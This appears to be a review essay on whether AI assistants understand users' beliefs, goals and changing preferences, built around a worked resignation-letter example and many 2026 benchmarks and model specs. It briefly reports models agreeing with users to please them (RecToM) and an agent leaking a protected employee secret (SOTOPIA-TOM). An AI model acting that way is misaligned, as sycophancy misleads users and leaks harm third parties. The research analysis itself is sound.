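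Phrasing made a large difference. With "I believe", the models' average accuracy was 28 points lower on false statements than on true ones, and with "I vaguely remember" it was 50 points lower. With "I seriously doubt", it was 14 points higher on false statements. One would expect this pattern if the models were checking the facts, since a fact-checker would agree with someone who doubts a falsehood.

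The models' written reasoning shows the same thing. In about 43% of the sampled answers, the model checked whether the statement was true. Those answers were right 25.1% of the time on false statements, compared with 75.8% for the rest. Telling the models that their job was not fact-checking raised accuracy on false statements from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Telling them to check facts lowered it to 37.2%. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models have the ability but answer the wrong question, and call this task confusion.

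That conclusion seems right for these models, but it may not hold for every assistant. The study tested no closed frontier models and used only single messages. Results varied widely even among the ten models. Llama 3.3 70B acknowledged at least 93% of the false beliefs introduced with "I believe", while Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B acknowledged about a third.

The test question is also strange, since people rarely ask an assistant what they themselves believe. The closest ordinary case is an assistant that keeps notes. If Maya asks for a summary of her plans, it should record that she was planning around three months' notice and tell her that her contract requires one month. An instruction to stop checking facts would help the assistant record her belief but prevent it from correcting her.

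### Missing the belief behind a request

KaBLE asks directly about the user's belief. Most requests only imply the belief, and models then often make the opposite error and go along with it. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) wrote questions about health, science and general knowledge that presupposed false claims to varying degrees. Reasoning models failed to challenge 26–42% of the false assumptions and were only 2–11% more accurate than models without reasoning.

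Unlike those assumptions, some beliefs don't appear in the wording of a request. In *XYBench*, Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied requests in which the user has settled on the wrong method and asks for help with it. In one example, a baker whose icing keeps sliding off some cupcakes asks what to add to thicken it. The icing is melting because the cakes are still warm, so thickening it won't fix the problem. The baker never says the icing is too thin, but the question makes little sense unless the baker believes it is.

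The researchers collected 1,741 real requests of this kind from the question-and-answer sites Stack Overflow and Stack Exchange. A reply counted as identifying the misconception if it steered the user away from the original method towards a better one, or recommended only the better one. The best models did this 60% of the time on Stack Overflow and 63% on Stack Exchange, while human answers did it 79–90% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, tied with GPT-5 on Stack Overflow, so making models larger doesn't seem to be enough to fix the problem.

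The human figures probably overstate how well people do. The researchers found these requests by searching for threads in which someone had mentioned an "XY problem", the community's name for this mistake, so at least one person had already noticed it. The measure may also underrate the models, because it is based only on the reply. A model that detected the warm cakes but didn't mention them would count as having missed them.

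Models did better when they had options to choose from. They chose a reply that addressed the misconception over one that answered the request literally in 71–84% of the Stack Overflow cases. Having options may have made the task easier, as it seemed to in FANToM, although models might also have chosen that reply just because it looked more thorough.

### Writing the beliefs down

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can go beyond answering questions about a story and list what its characters believe. For each of 895 short stories, models had to list the relevant facts and each character's beliefs, including those about other characters' beliefs. The reference lists had about 25 entries per story, roughly a third of them plain facts. The F1 score combines the share of a model's entries that match the reference with the share of reference entries that the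 model found.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at listing beliefs, scoring 61.63 out of 100, though it answered 80.67% of ordinary questions about the same stories correctly. Gemma-3 27B came second at listing beliefs but last of nine at answering questions. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but listed a character as knowing about events that happened in that character's absence. Similarly, an assistant could give Maya the right leaving date but have wrong notes on what she knows.

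The score of 61.63 is better than it looks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and it scored only 72.88 when the researchers compared its lists for 21 other stories with lists people had written. Replacing the model that judged the matches raised scores by 14 to 19 points. All the models also date from 2025 or earlier.

Models found plain facts more easily than a particular character's beliefs. In a second task, which gave them the beliefs to label, they correctly identified whether information was private, shared or public only 56–75% of the time. Most models were also worse at recognizing beliefs that a reader has to infer than beliefs the story states. Maya's belief about her notice period also has to be inferred.

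Unlike a reader of these stories, an assistant often doesn't know what the user has seen (the o in the formula). Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, studied recordings of pairs of people talking over an audio link, one searching a building and the other giving directions from an incomplete map. Three models read transcripts of six of these conversations and recorded each partner's beliefs, goals and commitments after every utterance. Two people did the same without video. The researchers compared all these records with one that people had made using video from the searcher's head camera.

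Across the six conversations, Claude Sonnet 4's records contained 1,510 entries that the video-based record neither confirmed nor contradicted, compared with 645 for o3-mini, 446 for a small Gemma model and 233 for the people. But the people's records had 958 contradictions between what the two partners believed, more than any model's, so people also struggled when they had only the words to work from.

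These counts are rough because language models did the counting. When the researchers checked the first conversation by hand, they found that 12% of the discrepancies o3-mini reported were wrong, as were 48% of those Claude reported in the people's records. They checked only reported discrepancies, so the study doesn't measure how many real misunderstandings between partners the models missed. Many of the unsupported entries were probably harmless, such as a note that the searcher wants to follow the director's directions. A similar guess in an assistant's saved notes, such as that Maya had checked her notice period with her employer, could do more damage.

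## Goals and intentions that depend on other people

Knowing what Maya believes about her notice period lets an assistant put the right date on her resignation letter. To write the rest, it also has to know what she wants, and her short request involves wants of several kinds:

- The request is what she asks for, which is a resignation letter that won't make Tom think she decided before the bonus.
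- The goal is what the letter is for. She wants to leave her job so that she can move north.
- Standing constraints are conditions she would expect any draft to meet but wouldn't think to state, such as that it says nothing untrue about her contract and sounds like her.
- A socially dependent intention is one she has only because of somebody else. Hers is that Tom should not come to hold a certain belief about her.

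A rough test for the last kind is whether it would disappear if the other person weren't involved. Without Tom, Maya would still want to move north and the company would still need a letter for its files, but she wouldn't care what the letter implied about the bonus.

Intentions that depend on other people differ in what it takes to fulfil them. If Maya has promised Tom that she will finish a project, she has to finish it or get him to release her, so an assistant that finds her an earlier leaving date may help her leave sooner but cause her to break her promise. If she wants to save face, perhaps by not admitting that she struggled in the job, her colleagues must not find out from anyone else either, including people she has confided in. Her role as an employee also brings expectations that she may not share. She will probably thank the company in her resignation letter because employees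 usually do, and an assistant that took the thanks as a sign of her feelings could misjudge her next request. If she wants to influence what Tom thinks, even an accurate and polite letter can fail, because success depends on what he concludes from it.

### One sentence, two intentions

Maya's sentence about Tom fits two situations. She may have made up her mind after the bonus came, perhaps when her father fell ill, and worry that the timing looks bad. In that case she is asking for help to prevent a false belief. Or she may have decided before it came and want to hide that, in which case she is asking for help to create a false belief.

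Her wording only slightly favours the innocent reading. If she had written "so Tom doesn't find out I decided before the bonus", she would have told the assistant that she did, because people can only find out things that are true. "Think" doesn't imply that she did, but someone with something to hide might well choose it too.

The date of the bonus would be much better evidence, but she has never given it. If the bonus came before week one, when she first asked for help leaving, she could easily have decided to leave after receiving it. If it came in week two, that order of events is harder to believe, though she might have been exploring her options without having decided. If it hasn't come yet, the innocent explanation is impossible, since she is already asking for a resignation letter.

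The right help also depends on when she decided. If she decided after the bonus, the letter could truthfully say when, for example that she decided to move when her father became ill, provided she is happy for Tom to know about that. If she decided before the bonus, the assistant would be writing a lie for her by including the same sentence.

A letter that gives only Maya's resignation and her last day is safe in both cases, because it contains nothing false and gives Tom no date to reason from. If Maya is innocent, it serves her less well, since Tom may still suspect her. The assistant could draft this letter and offer to add a line about what prompted the decision and when, which leaves the choice with her and doesn't accuse her of anything.

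Even if Maya decided early, she may have little to be ashamed of. If the bonus was for last year's work, she had earned it whatever her plans were, and she may only want to avoid an awkward last month with her manager. If the company paid it to keep her, hiding her decision may have got her money she would not otherwise have received. The contract may specify the bonus's purpose and whether she has to repay it if she resigns. The assistant should check, because a repayment clause would matter more to her than the wording.

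### What the developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI, which make Claude and ChatGPT, both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Anthropic uses its document in training. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, list five things that Claude should attend to when someone gives it a task. Most of their examples come from programming, but the list fits Maya's letter well:

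| Consideration | Example in the constitution | Maya's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate desires | Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several | She wants a letter she can send, so advice on writing one is too little |
| Final goals | Someone who wants one bug fixed also wants the program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs | The assistant should mention that her notice period is one month |
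| Background desiderata (unstated standards) | The user probably doesn't want Claude to switch programming languages | The tone should be formal, with no family news that Tom hasn't heard |
| Autonomy | Claude can object to the way a user wants a bug fixed, but should still do it that way | She decides whether and when to resign |
| Wellbeing | A user says that the boss will fire them if the code isn't fixed, and Claude considers whether to address the stress | Her father's illness may be weighing on her |

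None of the five is specifically about intentions towards other people. A separate distinction covers those people, between principals, whom Claude acts for and whose instructions carry weight, and third parties, whose interests Claude considers but whose instructions carry no weight. Maya is a principal and Tom is in effect a third party, so Claude should write the letter for Maya, but it can't ignore harm to Tom.

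On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. It wants its models to be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, leave people in charge of their own choices, and show care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness to human intent the foundation and describing it as understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models have to understand human intentions and values as well as specific instructions, so that they can use judgement in situations the instructions don't address.

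A new part of the Spec covers how a model should use information it already has about a user. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes several rules that are relevant to Maya. The model should keep what a user said separate from what it inferred. It shouldn't save a request made in one situation as a lasting preference, so if Maya asks for a guarded letter to Tom, it shouldn't assume she wants all her letters guarded. (How preferences change over months is a separate problem.) Inferred preferences may never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank.

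The Spec also asks for "contextual integrity", which means that information a user shared in one setting may be out of place in another. In its example, a woman once told the model that she was pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. An assistant could make the same mistake by mentioning her father's illness to explain Maya's resignation, even though the explanation is true and would make Tom more sympathetic.

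Both companies say their models don't always behave as these documents describe, so the documents are evidence of the developers' aims but can't show what an assistant will do with Maya's request.

### Deeper goals and the words of the request

The more an assistant infers from a request, the more easily it can replace what the user asked for with its own idea of what she needs. Suppose it infers that Maya's deeper goal is to leave on good terms with Tom, who may have to give her a reference. It might then conclude that honesty would serve her best and write a frank account of when she decided, which is the opposite of what she asked for. An assistant that followed only her words might write "I made this decision last week", which does what she asked but may be false.

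OpenAI's new Model Spec warns against following instructions only literally, and also against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). It says the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. For example, the model can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

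Askell and colleagues reach much the same position by appealing to the user's autonomy. They say that Claude may voice a concern but should then respect the user's wishes. They also say that Claude should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally", which describes the problem but gives little guidance on solving it.

In Maya's case, both documents seem to recommend that the assistant write the letter she asked for and mention anything she may have missed. She may not have considered, for example, that Tom is likely to ask her in person when she decided, and that she will have to answer him herself however the letter is worded.

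This works well when the main risk is that the user will regret her choice. It is less helpful if Maya has thought it through and still wants to mislead Tom, because she may never regret it and he is the one harmed. The assistant then has to weigh her wishes against his interests, and the balance probably depends on the kind of bonus it was. A letter that leaves out the timing seems acceptable either way, since employees don't have to tell a manager how their thinking developed. A false date is harder to defend, especially if the company paid the bonus to keep her.

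Mowshowitz objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. This criticism seems to apply to both the pregnancy and angry email examples. An example in which a user wants someone else to believe something the user knows is false would be more useful.

### Following intentions through a conversation

No published experiment tests a request quite like Maya's, but three benchmarks from 2026 each cover part of what it requires. *RecToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) tests whether models can follow what two people want as they discuss which film one of them should watch. It uses 336 written conversations between a seeker, who wants a film, and a recommender. In 253 of these, the seeker turned down one film and later accepted another, and in the other 83 they accepted none.

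Li and colleagues wrote 20,524 questions about these conversations. Some asked what a speaker intended by a particular line, first in broad categories (five for the recommender and four for the seeker) and then in narrower ones (10 and 16). A speaker can have several intentions in one line, such as asking for a recommendation and revealing a taste for horror, so more than one option could be right. Other questions asked whether the seeker was likely to watch a film, what the recommender believed about the seeker's attitude to it, what each speaker would do next, and whether a proposed next move would work.

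The models could partly recognize individual mental states, but they struggled to track intentions that changed during the conversation and to match the recommender's next move to those intentions. They did well on broad intentions and noticeably worse on fine-grained ones. Asking them to reason step by step helped only slightly and sometimes lowered accuracy. They also tended to approve whatever move the question proposed, which the researchers connect to the habit of agreeing with users to please them.

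The drop on fine intentions probably overstates the difference in understanding. When one or more options can be right, four options allow 15 possible selections and 16 options allow 65,535. A model that understood the seeker equally well in both cases would still have far more ways to answer incorrectly with 16 options.

Some of the answers marked correct are also debatable. In one conversation, the seeker asks for a Christmas film and says they love *Home Alone*. According to the answer key, the seeker is likely to watch it. That may be so, but people who ask for recommendations often want something they haven't seen.

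Intentions that depend on other people could cause a similar problem. The researchers decided whether a seeker had accepted a film by finding the line in which the seeker gave an opinion of it. A seeker who said "sounds great" to be polite, or to end the conversation, would presumably count as having accepted.

Of the three benchmarks, this one has the setting most like a person talking with an assistant. One person tries to help another, whose wants emerge gradually, often through a rejection. But the model doesn't take part in the conversation. It only reads it and picks from a list. The conversations average only about 14 turns, and they concern films, so a wrong guess wastes an evening of the seeker's time at most. The seeker also has no one like Tom whose reaction they care about.

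### Choosing words for their effect on other people

*Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (Liang and Nakamura, 2026) introduces *SocialMindChange*, a benchmark in which the aim is to change what people think and feel. Each of its 1,200 stories follows four characters through five connected scenes. For example, one character might be losing confidence while another competes with them and a third tries to help. The model takes the side of the helper, who has to encourage the first character without driving the competitor away.

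In the scored test, the model answers 80 multiple-choice questions per story instead of writing the helper's lines. The questions cover what the helper should say next, what a line would change in each character, why it would work, and which plan over all five scenes would lead to the desired ending. Some answers depend on what one character believes about another's beliefs or intentions, and this kind of reasoning has its own difficulties.

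Five graduate students averaged 76.6% correct. The nine models averaged 22.4%, and the best, GPT-4o, scored 48.9%. The models' average is not very informative because it includes DeepSeek-V2's score of 4.2%, which is worse than guessing among ten options. A score that low suggests that something other than social reasoning went wrong, perhaps the format of its answers.

GPT-4o's results on the different kinds of question are more interesting:

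| | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| What the helper should say next | 70% | 80% |
| What it would change, why, and which plan to follow | 37% | 77% |

These figures average the results for beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions. GPT-4o was nearly as good as people at picking the next line, but less than half as good at working out its effects. One explanation is that a supportive reply is easy to recognize by its tone, without predicting how the listener will take it. An assistant could likewise pick "after several weeks of careful thought" for Maya's letter by its tone.

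A language model wrote the storylines that determine the right answers, so in some cases another outcome might have been just as plausible. But people did well enough to show that the answers are mostly not arbitrary. The models tested are old, and today's might do much better.

The setting of *SocialMindChange* is further from ordinary assistance than RecToM's. Four people talk face to face, and the helper sees each reaction before speaking again. Maya's assistant never meets Tom and has only one letter to get right. It also knows him only through what she has said, while *SocialMindChange* gives the model a description of each character and their relationships. Still, Maya wants words chosen for their effect on a particular person, and *SocialMindChange* tests that skill while RecToM doesn't.

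### Deciding who may be told what

Maya has told the assistant things that Tom may not know, so the assistant must decide which of them to leave out of a message to him. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgement in 160 workplace scenarios, each with three to five AI agents in different roles. Each agent could write to everyone or send a private message. It knew some facts it could share openly, some it could share only privately and some it had to keep secret, and it needed facts that other agents held.

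In one scenario, a manager, a human resources agent and a finance agent plan layoffs. The human resources agent must not reveal that a particular employee is on protected leave. In a sample run, it revealed this in front of everyone, and the manager asked the finance agent about layoff policy when the human resources agent had the answer.

The researchers scored whether agents shared the information they should, asked the right colleague for what they lacked, kept secrets, and did all this quickly. They combined the four scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the fourth root, so that doing well on three can't make up for failing on the fourth. GPT-5 scored highest of the six models, at 62%.

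GPT-5's 62% combines four measures, so it doesn't mean that the model leaked secrets 38% of the time. An agent that scored 0.9 on any three of them and 0.2 on the fourth would also get 62%. YS and colleagues report that all the models had trouble seeking information they needed. An assistant with this weakness might never ask Maya when the bonus came.

When the researchers added a method based on tracking the other agents' beliefs, GPT-4o's rate of serious privacy violations fell from 9.9% to 2.7%, and its combined score rose from 15% to 40%. The method gave the highest combined score for five of the six models. A language model did the scoring, but when two of the researchers checked 30 conversations by hand, its judgements were right 94.7% of the time.

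Of the three benchmarks, only this one scores what models write to others, which makes it more like real assistance. It differs from Maya's situation in that all the agents in a scenario ran on the same model, and each spoke for its own role in a meeting. Her assistant works for her alone and drafts a letter to one person.

The agents also had written instructions about which facts were secret. Maya has given no such instructions about her father's illness, so her assistant has to infer whether she would want Tom to know, which is probably harder than following instructions. But she can read the letter before she sends it and delete anything Tom shouldn't see. She would lose that protection if she let the assistant send it for her.

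## Keeping track when a user's beliefs and preferences change

An assistant could understand exactly what Maya believes and wants in week one and still serve her badly in week three. By then she may have learned her real notice period, and she no longer wants a job near home. A stale value is a belief or preference that a user once expressed but no longer holds. An assistant can easily keep using one because it stays in the conversation or saved notes, often stated more plainly than whatever replaced it.

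### Kinds of change and what to record

Maya's mind could change in several ways, with different consequences for the work the assistant has already done:

- A correction replaces a belief that was false from the start. Maya reads the clause in her contract and sees that she has to give only one month's notice, so every draft with a date based on three months needs another look.
- New information replaces a belief that was reasonable when she formed it. She expected the bonus in March, and Tom tells her that it will come in May.
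- A changed goal is a change in what she wants, such as her switch to looking for work in the north. Her earlier applications weren't mistakes, but she can drop them.
- A life event can alter a preference that she never restates. She once asked for long replies with several options to compare. Now that she spends her evenings at a hospital, she would probably rather have one short recommendation, but it doesn't occur to her to say so.

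Users often say when they are correcting something or have a new goal. They rarely say that an event has changed how they like the assistant to reply, so the assistant has to infer both that the preference changed and what it changed to. The assistant's own replies can also change what a user believes, which raises separate problems.

In all these cases the assistant needs more than the latest value. For two of Maya's changes, a full record would look like this:

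| | Notice period | Where she wants to work |
|---|---|---|
| Present value | One month | The north |
| Earlier value | Three months | Near her current home |
| When it changed | Week three | Week two |
| Why it changed | She read the contract | Probably her father's illness |

Maya may refer to the earlier value, for example by asking for "the date we had at first". The time of the change shows which drafts used the old value. The reason suggests what else may have changed and whether the change will last. If her father recovers, she may want to stay where she is after all.

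Some memory systems delete a value when a new one arrives. *Transfiver* (2026) compared this with marking the old entry as retracted, using 44 cases from conversations in which a user stated something and later replaced it. For questions about the current value, both methods gave the model the same lines, so they did equally well. When asked for the old value, three models recovered it in 14 to 17 of the 44 cases if the entry had been kept, and in none if it had been deleted. In *TEM* (2026), another memory system, labelling old values as historical improved the answers even though the stored facts and their order stayed the same.

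The date of a change is harder to get right. *TEM* treats what the user says in a later conversation as a later state, which is wrong when the user reports an old event late. Maya mentions her father's illness in week two, but he may have been ill for months, which would affect any guess about when she decided to leave.

*The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) points out that a new detail from a user can be a late disclosure, a clarification, a correction, a reaction to the assistant's reply or a change of preference, and that the transcript alone doesn't show which. If Maya says in week three that she wants a short letter, she may have wanted one all along.

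### When someone announces the change

*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) uses DToM-Track to test whether models can follow changes in belief that a speaker announces. Language models played two characters who talked for about ten turns. Before each line, the character speaking produced a thought, such as "I believe that...", which the other character couldn't see. The researchers planned when a belief would change, usually between turns 4 and 8, and had the character signal the change with a phrase such as "Actually" or "I just realized".

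In one conversation, Alex wants a table for an anniversary dinner and assumes that the restaurant takes same-day bookings. Ben, the manager, explains that it needs 24 hours' notice. The researchers then asked what Alex believed before the change, what he believes now and when his belief changed. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The six models averaged:

| Question | Correct |
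|---|---|
| When the belief changed | 67.5% |
| What the character believes after the change | 63.9% |
| What the character believed before the change | 27.7% |

Nguyen and colleagues compare this with recency bias, people's tendency to give too much weight to the latest information when making judgements. The models did better on ordinary false-belief questions (44.7%) than on questions about the old belief, so the difficulty seems to go beyond attributing a belief that differs from reality.

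Scores varied widely around the 27.7% average. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large scored about 40% on the old belief, while two small Llama models scored 12.1% and 15.6%. A model that had lost the old belief and was guessing would score about 25%. Scoring 12% means preferring a wrong option, most likely the new belief, although accuracy figures don't show which option the model chose. Without the two small models, the average rises to about 35%, which is still poor.

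All six models are small or old by 2026 standards, and the study has no human scores for comparison. The researchers acknowledge that phrases like "Actually" may have made the new belief easier to spot. The old belief may also have been harder to identify, because a character announces the new belief aloud but the old one may appear mainly in the character's thoughts. Another language model had checked that each question could be answered from the conversation, but identifying the old belief could still have taken more inference.

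Results from an earlier benchmark, DynToM, suggest better memory for old beliefs. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind*) had a language model write 1,100 stories, each with five connected scenes in which a character's beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions change. On multiple-choice questions about what the character believed in a particular scene, GPT-4o was right 80.9% of the time. The wrong options included the character's beliefs in other scenes, so GPT-4o could usually tell an early belief from a late one.

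GPT-4o did much worse when the question was about the change itself, such as whether a belief had changed between two scenes, why it had changed, or how it had developed over all five scenes. On these questions it scored 44.5% for beliefs, compared with 77.6% for graduate students. Over the whole test, people scored 77.7% and GPT-4o, the best of ten models, scored 64.0%. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its score to 61.1%. Xiao and colleagues found that it would analyse each scene at length without comparing them.

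They also checked whether GPT-4o, when it answered correctly about a change, was also right about the scenes involved. In 8–16% of cases, depending on the kind of mental state, it was right about the change but wrong about at least one of the states involved. An assistant could similarly notice that Maya's plans have changed but be wrong about what they were before.

Changes in the middle of a story were the hardest to track. In stories with seven scenes, GPT-4o answered 56% of questions correctly about the change from the first scene to the second, but only 26% about the change from the third to the fourth. When the researchers removed everything after the fourth scene, that 26% rose to 47%, so the later scenes had interfered with tracking a change that was still in the text. Xiao and colleagues describe a U shape, with accuracy lowest in the middle, but in the seven-scene stories accuracy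 hardly recovered at the end (34% for the last change).

### When the user never states the new preference

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants could keep track of preferences that change because of events in a user's life. The benchmark used 360 simulated users, each with a six-month history of conversations with an assistant. These histories averaged about 4,300 turns and 163,000 tokens. A program recorded each user's preferences and the links between them, so that a change of diet, for example, could affect which restaurants the user liked. An event could alter two to five preferences. The user then mentioned the event in a short conversation without stating the new preferences.

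The benchmark has 4,245 questions. Each one shows a message from the user and five possible replies, and the model has to pick the reply that fits the user's current preference. When the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old one.

In one example, a restaurant owner, Mei Ling Chen, asks for comfort after a breakup and enjoys the assistant's stories and imagery. Over the next two months, she rebuilds after a fire, wins a heritage award and runs for city council. Her recorded preference changes from stories to step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks for "a confidence jolt". The reply based on her old preference tells her a story about an advocate walking to City Hall. The reply marked correct compares her to the Liberty Bell and gives her a line to repeat on air, which isn't obviously a step-by-step plan. It is also unclear why running for office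 should end someone's taste for stories. A model could notice all three events and reasonably conclude that she still likes stories.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models, with 52.8%. Ten models scored below 20%, the score expected from random guessing. When models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the old value more than a third of the time. Picking evenly among the four wrong replies would have given 25%. All 25 models favored the old value.

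Li and colleagues then varied the conditions. They compared the results with a subset of 981 original questions, so the first row here differs slightly from the results for the full benchmark:

| Version | Correct, unchanged preferences | Correct, changed preferences | Old value among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 28.9% | 26.0% | 38.2% |
| Preference at most 14 days old | 31.4% | 25.7% | 47.7% |
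| User states preferences explicitly | 29.0% | 27.2% | 49.7% |
| User only hints at preferences | 28.6% | 25.0% | 58.8% |
| Less strict selection of questions | 40.3% | 37.9% | 54.3% |

In the original version, models answered about 26% of the questions on changed preferences correctly and chose the old value in roughly 28%. They chose each of the other three replies only about 15% of the time. The models were evidently using the history to some extent, since they favored the old and current values over the rest, but they couldn't reliably tell which of the two was current.

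Multiple-choice answers may not reflect what an assistant would write by itself. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) adapted 120 of the questions about changed preferences so that a model had to write its own reply. The model's notes listed the old and new values for each change, but only 30.8% of the replies followed the current preference, and 29% went back to the old one.

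### Do models repeat whatever the user stated last?

In DToM-Track, models seem to lose a character's old belief, while in HorizonBench they seem to keep a user's old preference too long. Perhaps models report whichever belief or preference someone last stated outright, which would explain both results. The character in DToM-Track announces the new belief, but the user in HorizonBench never states the new preference. This explanation is an inference from comparing the two studies, and neither tested it.

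DynToM's results fit this explanation fairly well. Its scenes often state the character's beliefs openly, and GPT-4o could usually identify a belief from an early scene when the question named that scene.

The closest existing test is in *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026). In its dialogues, a user updates preferences about meals, music and learning, and then asks for the latest one. In one dialogue, the user first prefers to learn visually, then says that reading works better, and later remarks that "visual" was an earlier choice and is no longer current. When asked for the latest preference, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered "visual".

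When the user mentioned the old value again near the question, Qwen gave that value in 75.5–94.5% of dialogues, compared with 16% without the repetition. Some of these answers may be reasonable, because a user who brings up an old preference again may have gone back to it. The rate fell to 25.5% when the user made clear that the old value was in the past. Position also had its own effect, since reordering the same messages to put such a reminder closer to the question raised Qwen's rate from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o never gave the old value in either order.

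Other results count against the explanation that models follow the user's last outright statement. In HorizonBench, models chose the old value in 58.8% of wrong answers when the user had only hinted at it, compared with 49.7% when the user had stated it explicitly. If the explanation were right, the first figure should be lower than the second. In Sun and He's experiment, the notes stated the new preferences outright, yet almost as many replies followed the old ones.

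The time since the change could also explain part of the conflict. Dokme and Heck (2026) tested eight open models in *Lost with a Map*, using dialogues about tasks such as making bookings, in which the user changes a detail. They blocked the model's access to either the old mention or the new one and measured how far this shifted its choice between the two values. Immediately after the change, all eight models depended more on the new mention. Four turns later, the difference was no longer detectable in four of the models, and the other four depended more on the old mention. DToM-Track's conversations last only about ten turns, while HorizonBench's run to thousands, so models may favor the new value in DToM-Track partly because the change is recent.

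These results suggest that a model's answer depends on how plainly and how recently someone stated a value, but that models don't simply repeat the last statement. Old and new values seem to compete. Guo and colleagues found direct signs of this inside Qwen and an open Llama model. When the models gave an old value, a simple classifier trained on their internal activity still assigned the current value an average probability of more than 80%, so information about the current value was still present.

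An experiment could settle how much the last statement matters by giving the same user history two versions of a change. In one, Maya writes, "Actually, I now want a job in the north." In the other, she says only that she is moving north to be near her father. If models repeat the last outright statement, their errors should swap places:

| How the change appears | Where did she want to work at first? | Where does she want to work now? |
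|---|---|---|
| She announces it | Often wrong ("the north") | Mostly right |
| Her news implies it | Mostly right | Often wrong ("near home") |

If models are just bad at remembering values that have been replaced, they should struggle with the first question in both rows. The researchers would need to mention each value equally often and vary the number of turns between the change and the question. They should also let models answer in their own words. On another benchmark, Guo and colleagues found that Qwen was about equally accurate with and without answer options, but old values made up 82.1% of its errors when it wrote freely and 29.4% under multiple choice.

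Newer models handle many stated changes well. In one test by Guo and colleagues, the text gave a variable 256 old values before the current one. GPT-4o returned an old value in 32 of 36 cases even when it reasoned briefly, but GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. Four reasoning models each chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 purchasing and scheduling decisions in which the user revised the requirements.

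These models still fail when the history is complicated enough. In one test, they read logs of 2,048 dependent operations that moved parcels between 16 slots, then had to identify what a slot held. GPT-5.6 Sol was correct in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, though Opus reached its output limit in nine others. Both were correct in all 40 cases when they saw the final state directly. Maya's plans will change far fewer times than that, so the bigger risk for her is probably a change she doesn't state.

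### Is updating the main bottleneck?

Li and colleagues go further and call tracking changes the primary bottleneck in personalizing replies over long periods. They have good evidence that it is difficult. On the full benchmark, all 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, and on average the difference persisted in every variant. It also persisted when the history was shorter, so length can't explain all of it.

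But the difference is small. On the 981-question subset, models were right about unchanged preferences only 28.9% of the time, against 26.0% for changed ones. On the full benchmark, the figures were 27.9% and 25.1%. If a new method made updating perfect, so that models did as well on changed preferences as on unchanged ones, they would gain about three points and still get more than 70% of the questions wrong. Whatever causes most of the errors also affects preferences that never changed.

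The gap might be larger if the questions were easier, because weak models score so low that they have little room to do worse. The gap averages about four points among the five most accurate models and is nearly seven for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Updating therefore matters more for more accurate models, but it still explains only a small part of their errors.

The way the researchers selected questions probably accounts for some of the rest. They wanted questions that a model couldn't answer without the user's history, so they gave each candidate to five models without the full history and kept it only if all five were wrong. About 9% of the candidates passed. The researchers then scored 25 models, including four of those five: GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash, o4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. If one of these four ignored the history and repeated its earlier answers, it would score 0%, so 20% is not a fair baseline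 for it. The same is true to a lesser degree of any model that tends to give similar answers.

Li and colleagues attribute the scores below 20% to a tendency to choose the old value, but eight models also scored below 20% on unchanged preferences, where there was no old value to choose. The filter used to select questions explains the low scores better. It may also inflate the apparent preference for old values, because it removes questions whose correct reply looks natural without the history and keeps those where another reply, sometimes the stale one, looks better. A fairer baseline than 25% would be how often models pick the stale reply without seeing the history.

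A looser filter, which kept a question if at least three of the five models were wrong, raised average accuracy from 27.0% to 38.9%. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 53.2% to 73.7%. Much of the difficulty therefore depends on which questions the researchers kept.

People found the task hard too. In two rounds of checks with about 900 questions, three annotators read the profile and history for each question. Their majority vote matched the answer key 63.7% of the time in the first round and 56.4% in the second. The researchers ran these checks while they were still improving the benchmark, so the scores aren't directly comparable with the models'. But if careful readers often disagree with the key, a model that scores 52.8% may be closer to the practical limit than it seems. The annotators' comments point to questions like Mei Ling's, where several replies could suit the same person.

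Li and colleagues argue that people go wrong by choosing among plausible readings, while models go wrong by sticking to old preferences. The models' extra choices of the old value partly support this, but most of their wrong answers were something other than the old value. HorizonBench shows that stale values are a common error across models, but not that fixing them would eliminate most errors.

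### Changes that a remark implies

An event like Mei Ling's run for office leaves the new preference fairly uncertain. Other remarks make the change clear to most listeners. If Maya once said that she cycles to work and now says that she has broken her leg, an assistant shouldn't plan a cycling route for this week. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 cases like this, in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without explicitly contradicting it. Both remarks appear in a history of up to 150,000 tokens.

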